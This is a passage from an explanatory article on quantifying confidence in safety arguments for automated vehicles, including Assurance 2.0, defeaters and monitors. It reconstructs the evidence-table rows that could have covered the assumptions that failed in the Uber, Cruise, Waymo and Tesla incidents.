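Confidence figures can sometimes be multiplied even when the steps aren't independent. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers a claim that a developer takes a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer has to detect a new kind of cyberattack, revise the safety case and take the system offline. The estimated confidence in these steps is 48%, 81% and 56%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, point out that each step assumes the success of the ones before it. The product, about 22%, is therefore exact, whereas the minimum rule would have given 48%.

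### When "or" should be "and"

Ramakrishna and colleagues write that the stationary-leader and moving-leader driving modes both need sufficient evidence, but they join the two with OR.

It's an understandable mistake, because at any moment the leader is either stationary or moving. But the car has to be safe whichever it is. With M₁ and M₂ for the modes and ∨ for "or":

(M₁ ∨ M₂) → safe is equivalent to (M₁ → safe) ∧ (M₂ → safe)

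Suppose the score is 0.9 for a stationary leader and 0.3 for a moving one. OR gives the braking claim 0.9, while AND gives it 0.3. With OR, the developer could remove all the evidence about moving leaders and the claim's score would stay at 0.9.

OR does suit real alternatives, such as two sensors that can each trigger the brakes. The maximum rule is cautious here. If two independent sensors each work with probability 0.9, at least one works with probability 0.99, but the rule still gives 0.9. It gives OR the lowest score that the dependence could allow, while the rule for AND gives the highest, so the two rules err in opposite directions.

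### The case against confidence scores

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) of NASA reviewed twelve methods for calculating confidence. They changed the inputs to the inventors' own examples and checked whether the results still made sense. They found counterexamples for nine methods. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and they considered the third's example an unsuitable starting point.

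One counterexample concerns a Dempster–Shafer method and a system with 21 hazards. Graydon and Holloway made the evidence for one hazard very poor, then merged 19 of the others into a single hazard without changing how the system behaves:

| Version of the argument | Calculated support for the safety claim |
|---|---|
| 21 hazards, good evidence for every hazard | 0.80 |
| 21 hazards, very poor evidence for one | 0.77 |
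| Same system, with 19 hazards merged into one | 0.08 |

In the middle version, the good evidence hides an uncontrolled hazard. The last two versions describe the same system with the same evidence, yet only one of them passes under the method.

In another method, when confidence that the hazard list was complete fell from 85% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89% to 86%. Someone using the method would still be fairly sure that the system was safe even if they were almost certain that the list had gaps.

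DeepNNCar's minimum rule avoids both results in the table. If one required claim scores 0.05, so does its parent, however many other claims score well. But the ratings inside each row follow a method by Nair and colleagues, which is one of the nine. That method assesses a hazard log with questions such as whether different people wrote and checked it and whether there is information on their competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers who work independently and have a long record of incompetence. The record counts as information on their competence, so the answers could all be "absolutely" and the log would earn very high confidence. DeepNNCar does rate developers' knowledge itself, but those ratings don't show whether the LIDAR works.

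Graydon and Holloway mainly object that nobody has shown that typical engineers get trustworthy results from these methods. They don't claim that the mathematics is wrong. They suggest testing whether different people reach similar scores, whether scores stay stable across acceptable arguments for the same system, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Consistency alone wouldn't be enough, since a method that always gave "medium" would be consistent. Until such evidence exists, they see no good reason to use the scores when deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

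### What the defenders reply

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples involve calculating confidence in arguments that reviewers should already have rejected. In their approach, reviewers first check the logic and look for reasons why the claims might be wrong. A claim that one of the 21 hazards is under control would fail at this point if its evidence were very poor, and nobody would calculate a score until the developer had fixed the problem.

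For the hazard list, they add a side claim that the list is complete. A side claim states a condition that a step in the argument needs. Confidence in safety is then confidence in the hazard claims multiplied by confidence in the side claim. If confidence in the hazard claims is 90%, lowering confidence in the side claim from 85% to 0.1% lowers confidence in safety from 76.5% to about 0.1%. That drop is much more plausible than a fall from 89% to 86%.

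They consider the example of merged hazards contrived, because a sensible argument divides along natural lines. This answer is weaker, since engineers can reasonably disagree about where one hazard ends and another begins. Weighting hazards by risk works better. Suppose two hazards each account for half the risk, with confidence of 95% and 50%. The average is 72.5%. Splitting the first hazard into ten equal parts, each still at 95%, raises the simple average to 90.9%. With risk weighting, the ten parts together keep half the weight, so the average stays at 72.5%.

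For three equally weighted claims with probabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, Bloomfield and Rushby's averaging rule gives 0.85. The probability that all three are true can't exceed 0.8, so reading 0.85 as the probability that the whole system is safe would be too optimistic. Bloomfield and Rushby intend the score to measure how much of the concern about the parent claim the evidence has removed, and they leave it to the logical review to establish that every claim is true.

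Bloomfield and Rushby have also changed their method. They used to multiply confidence or add up doubts at every step, but now recommend this only in special cases, partly because the top claim always ended up with a very low score. In their new report, they answer the counterexamples with worked examples rather than a study of real engineers or accident records, so Graydon and Holloway's main objection still stands.

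One use they suggest is estimating the consequences of a wrong argument:

risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

P is confidence in the argument. In the earlier pedestrian example, suppose the camera misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 if the argument is right and 1 in 50 if it is wrong. The expected miss rate is then about 1 in 480 with P = 0.9, from the minimum rule, and about 1 in 180 with P = 0.729, from multiplication. Even if neither value of P is reliable, nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, as it did with the dirty lens.

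### Writing down the reasons for doubt

The review before any scoring is part of Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in their manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Developers search for defeaters, which are recorded reasons why a claim or the step supporting it might be wrong. They have to answer each defeater or explicitly accept the remaining risk.

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a log showing that DeepNNCar failed to detect the leader. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim that may still be true, such as the use of test images from the same laps as the training images. A developer would respond to the log by finding and fixing the fault, and to the reused laps by running a new test.

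For DeepNNCar, the record might begin like this:

| Defeater | Kind | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The follower hit the leader in a dim corner | Rebutting | Add a lamp, limit the ODD to lit tracks and repeat the test |
| A good image doesn't show that the network recognises a car | Undercutting | Add the network's own test to the argument |
| Nobody has measured the stopping distance | Undercutting | Measure it on the track, at top speed |
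| Someone might unplug a lamp during a session | Undercutting | Accept, if the car stops when the image goes dark |

Assurance 2.0 would have exposed the missing network test in another way, because it separates what a test measured from what the result means. For example, the measured claim might be "The network found the car in 95% of the test images", and the useful claim "The network finds the leader on the track". The step from the first to the second needs its own justification, such as a side claim that the images resemble the track.

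If some doubt remains, the developer can weaken the claim. An engineer who is 90% confident that a system meets a demanding safety level might become 99% confident, after further modelling, that it meets a lower one. The weaker claim may be enough for a small car on an indoor track.

Before a risk can be accepted, Bloomfield and Rushby require an estimate of how likely it is and how much harm it could do. Anything above the agreed threshold has to go back for a fix. Small risks also add up. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten unresolved warnings from a program that checks code might be tolerable, but not a hundred.

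### Applying Assurance 2.0 to a self-driving car

Assurance 2.0 has no guidance on where developers should look for defeaters. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, by researchers at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, proposes a more systematic way to search for them. It covers vehicles driven by end-to-end AI, where one learned system handles everything from sensor data to driving.

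The framework divides development into requirements, testing and the period after deployment, then breaks each phase into smaller steps. At every step, developers consider six headings borrowed from factory quality control: man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. For a test of DeepNNCar's obstacle detector, the headings might prompt these questions:

| Heading | Possible defeater |
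|---|---|
| Man | The person who labelled the images also trained the network |
| Machine | The test ran on a desktop computer instead of the Raspberry Pi |
| Method | Training and test images came from the same laps |
| Material | No image shows a black car |
| Measurement | The test counted images, so 20 misses in a row look the same as 20 scattered ones |
| Environment | Every image comes from a brightly lit track |

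Developers fill in spreadsheets, which a program can turn into diagrams. This makes it easier to update the safety case as the vehicle changes, and it ensures that someone considers the lighting, though not that they think of a dark corridor. The paper lists confirmation bias as a current limitation of Assurance 2.0, along with measuring confidence, managing leftover doubts and handling defeaters in practice.

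Sorting claims under separate headings doesn't make them independent, either. A developer might record the dark corridor under "environment" in the camera row and resolve it by fitting a more sensitive camera. That would fix the camera row, but the new images might be grainier than those used to train the obstacle detector and the learned steering program. The defeater therefore has to stay open in the other four rows until someone has tested them with the new images.

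## When an assumption failed on the road

Investigation reports and recall filings often contain enough detail to trace an incident back to an assumption. They rarely show whether the company had written that assumption down, because full safety cases are not public. The table rows for these incidents are therefore reconstructions of what a developer could have written beforehand, with invented thresholds. Such rows are easy to write after a crash, so it also matters whether anything would have prompted a developer to write them earlier.

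### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own ADS, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, lists what the software made of her as the car approached at about 70 km/h:

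| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
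| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian from about 107 metres away, and the system reported no faults. The software failed to predict that she would keep walking. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It then predicted her path from the typical goal of that kind of object. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects, which had no goal, would stay where they were.

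The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have given her the goal of crossing, because it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted a crossing from her speed, but only if it had classified her as a pedestrian and kept that classification. The prediction therefore assumed that pedestrians cross at crosswalks and that an object keeps its classification from one moment to the next.

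It isn't known whether Uber had recorded either assumption, but people at the company knew the crosswalk assumption was false. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators regularly met people crossing elsewhere, and their training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road. If the row for path prediction had listed "pedestrians cross at crosswalks", any operator or trainer who read it could have objected.

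### One second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or an increase in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber was worried about false alarms, so the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. It didn't alert her until that second ended. By then it could no longer avoid the crash within its limits, so it sounded an alarm and planned only a gentle slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

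The car was about 22 metres away when the emergency began. Police tests showed that it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would have stopped it in 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force instantly. In practice it was probably too late to stop, but not too late to slow down. The limit on how quickly braking could increase made a large difference:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate impact speed |
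|---|---|
| As happened | 63 km/h |
| Up to 7 m/s², increasing by 5 m/s² each second | 56 km/h |
| Up to 7 m/s², increasing by 20 m/s² each second | 37 km/h |

The last two speeds are estimates from the published figures. Under the old limit, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force, longer than the time left. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20, removed the one-second delay and let the software brake hard even when braking could only reduce the impact speed.

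Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with that braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but in a closed-course test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, a standard car also avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

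### An operator who was watching a video

With braking suppressed, safety depended on the operator. Uber's written rules required operators to monitor the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and prohibited phone use. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash. The operator was streaming a video on her phone and had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds.

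P(not A) in the formula for an occasional failure was therefore at least 0.34 on this trip. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, of whom Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Those cases were evidence against the assumption that the operator was attentive. Yet in autumn 2017, Uber cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which removed a colleague who might have noticed the phone.

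A track test would not have shown whether an operator would stay attentive on the road either. An operator who expects a dummy to appear will probably watch for it, but may stop watching after hours in which nothing happens. Research cited by the NTSB shows that people become worse at detecting an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer. Improving the software could therefore make the operator a less reliable safeguard.

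Reconstructed rows:

| Claim | Evidence type | Assumption | Check | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software predicts the path of a person crossing anywhere on the route within one second of detecting them | Night track tests with a dummy pushing a bicycle, away from crosswalks | Each object keeps its classification for at least one second | Count the changes per object in every drive log | Keep the earlier positions; slow down |
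| The operator brakes in time when the software does not | Reaction times during ordinary shifts | The operator looks away for no more than two seconds at a time | Camera monitors the operator's gaze continuously | Sound an alarm, then stop the car |

The check on classifications would have needed no new test drives, since the cars already logged the data. Uber later fixed the prediction software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian from 88 metres away and stopped the car in time. This result is regression evidence for one known case and does not show how the software would handle other cases, such as someone pushing a wheelbarrow.

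### San Francisco, March 2023: the front half of a bus

Software at Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis, relied on an old prediction for too long, whereas Uber's discarded old information too soon.

On 23 March 2023, an articulated bus pulled out from a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), a filing to NHTSA, gives the sequence:

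1. The car detected both the front and rear sections of the bus.
2. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section completely hid the front one.
3. The software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving and that the rear section would follow it.
4. The bus slowed down, and the car braked too late.

The car hit the bus at about 16 km/h, according to The Robot Report. The rear section was in plain view the whole time. If the software had treated it as an ordinary vehicle that was slowing down, the car would probably have stopped. Modelling a bus in two parts normally helps to predict how it will turn, but here it made the prediction worse.

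The failed assumption was that the hidden part of a vehicle keeps moving as predicted. Cruise does not say whether anyone had written this assumption down, and the cause field in the filing reads "not reported". According to the filing, the problem began with a software release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. Earlier driving records were therefore not evidence about this behaviour, and a software version column in the evidence table would have shown which records predated the release.

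Reconstructed row:

| Claim | Evidence type | Assumption | Check | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car stops behind a slowing bus when it can detect only the rear section | Simulation with buses that turn and then brake at different rates | The rear section stays within 0.5 m of its predicted position | Compare predicted and measured positions ten times a second | Use the measured speed and ignore the hidden section |

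If the bus braked at 1.5 metres per second squared, its rear would be 0.5 metres short of the predicted position after about 0.8 seconds, and the check would then override the prediction. The check works for any vehicle that departs from its predicted path, so nobody has to foresee a bus blocking the view of its own front.

Cruise updated the software on all its cars within two days and recalled 300 units. It reported no other collision from the same cause, but this is weak evidence that the fault was harmless, because the situation is rare and the faulty release was in use for only ten weeks.

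### San Francisco, October 2023: pulling over with a person underneath

On the night of 2 October 2023, a person driving a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the timelines from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other by the engineering consultancy Exponent:

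| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h in the next lane |
| −2.0 | Cruise's software stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h; the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
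| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes the software begin a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 6 m |

Whether the car could have avoided hitting her is disputed. Exponent found that the car could not have predicted the accident (Carrier Management, 2024). Koopman points out that Exponent's own analysis shows the car would have missed her if it had begun braking as soon as she entered its lane. This is plausible, but the margin is small. A car travelling at 30 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in just under 5 metres, which leaves about 0.2 seconds for delays. Koopman also argues that the car should have slowed down simply because a car and a pedestrian had collided in the next lane.

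The dragging is easier to trace to an assumption. Cruise's software chose the car's response to a collision based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car pulled over to get out of traffic, and in others it stayed where it was. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software classified this collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over. The car's body blocked much of the LIDAR's view of the pedestrian, who was low and close to the bumper. Koopman adds that a mapping error contributed to the decision to move.

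Pulling over was safe only if nobody was under the car. The software could not reliably tell whether anyone was, although a side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, meaning that the parts worked as designed, so a table of only component tests could have shown a pass in every row.

The public documents don't show whether Cruise had listed "nobody is under the car" as an assumption, and Quinn Emanuel excluded the company's safety processes from its investigation. The recall covers software going back to October 2021, so the rule for choosing a response had been in use for up to two years. It had probably rarely been used after a collision with a pedestrian, because this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. Those miles therefore provided almost no evidence about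 what the car would do after running someone over.

Reconstructed row:

| Claim | Evidence type | Assumption | Check | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a collision, the car moves only if nobody is underneath or touching it | Track tests with dummies lying at the front, side and rear | The sensors cover the ground under and beside the car | Map of blind areas; count of people tracked before and after the impact | Stay put until a remote worker has viewed the cameras |

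A developer who tried to fill in this row would have found that the LIDAR did not cover the ground near the bumper. The count of people would also have been a warning, because the software had tracked a pedestrian a few seconds earlier and then lost her position.

A car that stays stopped can also block streets and emergency vehicles. City officials had criticised Cruise for this, and Koopman suggests that the pressure may have influenced the design. He considers a short wait for remote help justified after a collision. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car had been moving again for up to three seconds. Cruise recalled 950 units and reported that the car would have remained stationary with the updated software.

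### San Francisco, December 2025: too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco and at one point affected 130,000 customers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes robotaxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers. Waymo paused the service and told its cars to park, then returned them to their depots in waves.

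The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. They depended on only a few cars needing help at the same time. On an ordinary day, requests from different cars are mostly unrelated, but a power cut triggers many at once.

An invented example shows why success in small power cuts was weak evidence. The number of remote workers needed is

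N × d × q × h

where N is the number of cars on the road, d is how many dark lights each moving car reaches per minute, q is the share of lights at which it asks for help, and h is the time in minutes to answer. Suppose 800 cars each reach a dark light every three minutes, ask at 5% of them, and need one minute of a worker's time. Then 800 × 1/3 × 0.05 × 1 ≈ 13 workers would be busy all the time.

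With only ten workers, a queue forms. Waiting cars don't reach new lights, so they make no new requests. The queue stops growing once only about 600 cars are moving, because they generate ten requests a minute, which is as many as the workers can handle. The other 200 cars are stuck, and each waits around 20 minutes. A fleet of 600 cars would have had almost no backlog, apart from short random peaks. A procedure can therefore work well for years and fail soon after the fleet grows by a third. The real queue could be worse, since stopped cars also block moving ones. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote staff may have to free the cars in a particular order rather than treat each one separately.

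Waymo has not disclosed whether its safety case set a limit on simultaneous requests. Its release criteria cover improper stops and stranded cars, but a rate measured on ordinary days would not show how the whole fleet behaves in a power cut.

Reconstructed row:

| Claim | Evidence type | Assumption | Check | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car that asks for confirmation gets an answer within 30 seconds | Simulation of a city-wide power cut with the current fleet and staff | Requests arrive no faster than staff can answer them; the mobile network works | Length of the queue, every few seconds | Keep other cars out of the area; waiting cars park without needing an answer |

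The power cut also knocked out cellular service, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The row therefore has to include the mobile network, because hiring more remote workers would not help a car that can't reach them.

Waymo's main remedy is to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce q, the share of lights at which they send a request. The remedy also adds the assumption that the information is correct and reaches the cars in time.

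Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he called on regulators to demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. That would be a harder test because an earthquake could cut power, damage roads and disable the network at the same time, when ambulances and fire engines would need the streets.

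### Tesla: detecting a poor camera view

The last case concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is a driver assistance system, not an ADS. It steers and controls speed, but a human driver has to supervise it. NHTSA describes it as relying exclusively on cameras, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. Earlier versions also used radar. After dropping radar, Tesla introduced software that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor and warn the driver, Carscoops reports.

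NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 into Tesla crashes in sun glare, fog and similar conditions. It is examining whether the detection software fails to recognise when its view is poor and warn the driver. The agency's summary lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the agency suspects Tesla of under-reporting such crashes. If so, nine is too low, and any evidence table row that used Tesla's own crash count would also understate the total.

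In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. This step is required before a recall but doesn't always lead to one, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026). NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, shows that the agency was still gathering evidence from Tesla, so the defect is an allegation under investigation.

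If NHTSA is right, the assumption that failed was that FSD can tell when its cameras have a poor view. Tesla built software to deal with this danger, so it must have recognised it in some form. That software needed its own claim and test, like the blockage detectors for dirty lenses.

The task is difficult with cameras alone. An image of an empty road in fog can look much like an image in which fog hides a stopped lorry. If a radar detected the lorry, its data would conflict with the camera's, but a second camera looking into the same fog would probably miss the lorry too.

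The warning also has to arrive early. Suppose a driver takes 2.5 seconds to react at 100 km/h and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car needs about 125 metres to stop: 69 before it starts to slow and another 55 under braking. If the cameras can detect a stopped vehicle only from 80 metres, a warning triggered by that vehicle comes too late. The system therefore has to warn about the fog itself, before it detects any vehicle in it.

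Reconstructed row:

| Claim | Evidence type | Assumption | Check | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver gets a warning before the detection distance falls below the stopping distance | Track and road tests in fog, dust and low sun | Camera images alone show how far the system can detect a vehicle | Compare its estimate with a separate visibility meter on test cars | Slow down early; do not offer the function in those conditions |

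Tesla has updated its detection software, but the new version might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News. Nine cases are too few to estimate how often the update works, and they exclude trips on which a warning came in time. Still, if the other six crashes would have happened anyway, the update alone is weak support for the claim in the row.

### Sorting the failures

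The five cases involve six assumptions. Since the safety cases are not public, the last column is a judgement, and a document that came to light later could move an entry:

| Assumption | Known to be written down? | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians cross at crosswalks (Uber) | No | Never stated |
| The operator watches the road (Uber) | Yes, as a work rule | Stated but hardly monitored |
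| The hidden half of a bus keeps moving (Cruise) | No | Outside the test conditions |
| Nobody is under the car when it pulls over (Cruise) | No | Never stated |
| Only a few cars need confirmation at once (Waymo) | No | Outside the conditions in which the procedure had worked |
| The system detects a poor camera view (Tesla) | Partly, since Tesla built software for it | Stated, but with an unreliable monitor if NHTSA is right |

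Four of the six concern a fallback: the human operator, the pullover after a collision, the remote confirmation and the visibility warning. Developers add fallbacks because the main system might fail, so fallbacks often have to work when conditions are already bad, and they are rarely needed in normal driving. The rows for fallbacks therefore need their own tests in bad conditions, such as a power cut or a person on the ground.

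Some of these failures could fit more than one description. If an internal Waymo plan included a staffing limit, that assumption would belong with those that were stated but not monitored. The crosswalk assumption is also hard to place, because Uber prepared its operators for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks but did not design its software for them.

Newer incidents may also belong in the table. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended motorway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. It also reports that Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. These accounts don't explain why the cars behaved this way. In the construction zones, the software might have missed the cones, misread them or relied on an old map, and each cause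 would need a different row.

NHTSA now wants to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them. A standard school bus test would make it harder to leave that situation out, but it would cover only the buses, streets and lighting used in the test.

### Where a better table would probably not have helped

Uber already had a written rule on phone use, a camera facing the operator and records of 18 violations, but no supervisor regularly watched the recordings. An evidence table might have assigned someone that job, though Uber didn't reliably follow its other written rules either. Its policy required drug tests before and during employment and after a crash, yet the operator never took one. The NTSB attributed such lapses to an inadequate safety culture and noted that the company had no safety division or formal safety plan.

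A table would probably not have prevented the bus collision unless it included a general check on predictions. Few people would list "a bus hides its own front half and then brakes" among their assumptions. Cruise deployed a fix within two days of learning about the problem, which suggests that the problem was harder to find than to fix.

The people who fill in a table can also dismiss a correct entry. After the October crash, according to Koopman, Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the car could have been expected to track the pedestrian. If someone had proposed a row about a person thrown from the next lane, the same staff might have deleted it as too unlikely. Requiring a written reason for every deleted row would at least have left a record of the decision.

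After the crash, Cruise separately failed to tell regulators what had happened, and even a complete and accurate evidence table would not have prevented that. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise tried to play them the full video but never mentioned the dragging aloud, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later.

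## Keeping the table valid and reviewing it

After launch, street lamps fail, camera windows get scratched, and updates replace the tested software. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and self-driving vehicles, warns that changes like these can invalidate a claim during operation even if it was well supported at launch. Someone therefore has to keep checking the assumptions, and a different person has to check the table.

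### Signal, threshold, response, deadline and owner

A developer can check an assumption during a drive with an onboard monitor, so that the car can react within seconds. A developer can also check it with a safety performance indicator (SPI), usually across a whole fleet and over days or weeks. An SPI is a measurement with a threshold that shows whether a claim or assumption still holds in operation. UL 4600 has a chapter on SPIs.

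Both need the same five entries: the signal to measure, the threshold that triggers a response, the response itself, its deadline and the owner responsible for it. The owner also needs the authority to act. According to the survey, human intervention gives limited protection when people lack information, time or authority.

The signal is often the hardest entry to fill in, as Schubert, Loba and colleagues show in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026), which draws on a German research project with four prototype vehicles. For example, safety engineers would like to monitor the probability that the detector misses a pedestrian on a crosswalk. The car can't measure this directly because it has no record of the pedestrians it missed. The engineers who built the detector may therefore propose a substitute, such as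 how much the outputs of several versions of the network differ for the same image. They may also measure conditions that affect detection, such as time of day, weather and the car's speed.

Using a substitute measure means assuming that it gets worse when detection does. For example, several networks trained on the same images might all miss the same pedestrian, so they would agree perfectly even though detection had failed.

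Schubert and colleagues recommend looking for signals in two ways. Safety engineers start from the claims and ask what could make them false, while the people who built each function start from the ways it fails. These developers often know about undocumented assumptions, especially in older parts of the system.

### A monitor for low light

The road car's table includes the assumption that street lighting at crossings is at least 20 lux. A yearly survey checks the lamps, but one could fail the day after the survey. The developer could add these checks, in which the numbers are invented:

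| Entry | Onboard monitor | SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Light at the crossing ahead, estimated from the camera's exposure and the brightness of the image | Share of night encounters with pedestrians at crossings below 20 lux |
| Threshold | 25 lux | 2% over four weeks |
| Response | High beams; slow from 40 to 27 km/h | Stop night service on the affected streets |
| Deadline | 8 m before the crossing | 24 hours |
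| Owner | Head of the perception team | Head of fleet operations |

The monitor's threshold is 25 lux instead of 20 because the estimate could easily be a few lux too high.

The deadline determines how far ahead the monitor has to work. If the monitor takes half a second to decide, the car travels 5.6 metres in that time. Slowing gently to 27 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, takes another 16.8 metres. Adding the last 8 metres gives 30.4, so the monitor has to assess the light at the crossing from about 31 metres away. A light sensor on the roof would be no use, because the car might still be under a working lamp when the next one is out.

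The SPI's threshold comes from the parent claim. Suppose the claim allows the car to fail in at most 3 of 10,000 night encounters. The car fails in 1 of 10,000 when the light is adequate, in 5% when it is too dark and the car doesn't slow down, and in 0.1% when it is too dark but the car does slow down. With q for the share of encounters that are too dark and m for the share of those that the monitor misses,

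P(failure) = 0.0001 × (1 − q) + q × (0.05 × m + 0.001 × (1 − m))

Without a monitor, m is 1, and the claim holds only if q is at most 0.4%. With a monitor that misses no more than 18% of dark crossings, q can rise to 2%. A developer who relaxes one threshold therefore has to recalculate the other.

### A missed alarm and a false alarm

Suppose a lamp has failed and the light is down to 4 lux at a crossing with a brightly lit shop window behind it. The camera shortens its exposure because of the window, and the monitor estimates 30 lux, so there is no alarm and the car continues at 40 km/h. The car detects a pedestrian in dark clothes from only 9 metres away and is still doing about 31 km/h when it reaches them. At 27 km/h, it would have stopped in 7.8 metres.

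The developer could fix this by measuring only the brightness of the road surface at the crossing. But suppose the city then resurfaces a street with black asphalt, which reflects little light. The lamps provide 40 lux, the monitor estimates 15, and every car slows down for a false alarm. Drivers behind the cars get annoyed, and after a few hundred alarms someone will probably suggest lowering the threshold. Uber's worry about false alarms led to the one-second delay in braking in Tempe.

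False alarms also distort the SPI. If 2% of encounters are too dark, and the monitor raises an alarm in 90% of those and in 3% of the others, it raises an alarm in 4.7% of all encounters. About 62% of these alarms are false. Someone who took the alarm rate as the share of dark crossings would get more than twice the true figure. The developer can correct for this if it knows both error rates:

q = (alarm rate − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = (0.0474 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 2%

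Missed alarms are harder to find because the log doesn't mark them. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that starts recording data when a monitor raises an alarm. This makes sense because they put one research vehicle's sensor output at about 33 gigabytes per kilometre. But it leaves out the approaches where the monitor should have raised an alarm and didn't. The developer should also save a random sample of approaches without an alarm, and send someone to some of those crossings with a light meter.

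### What happens to the parent claim

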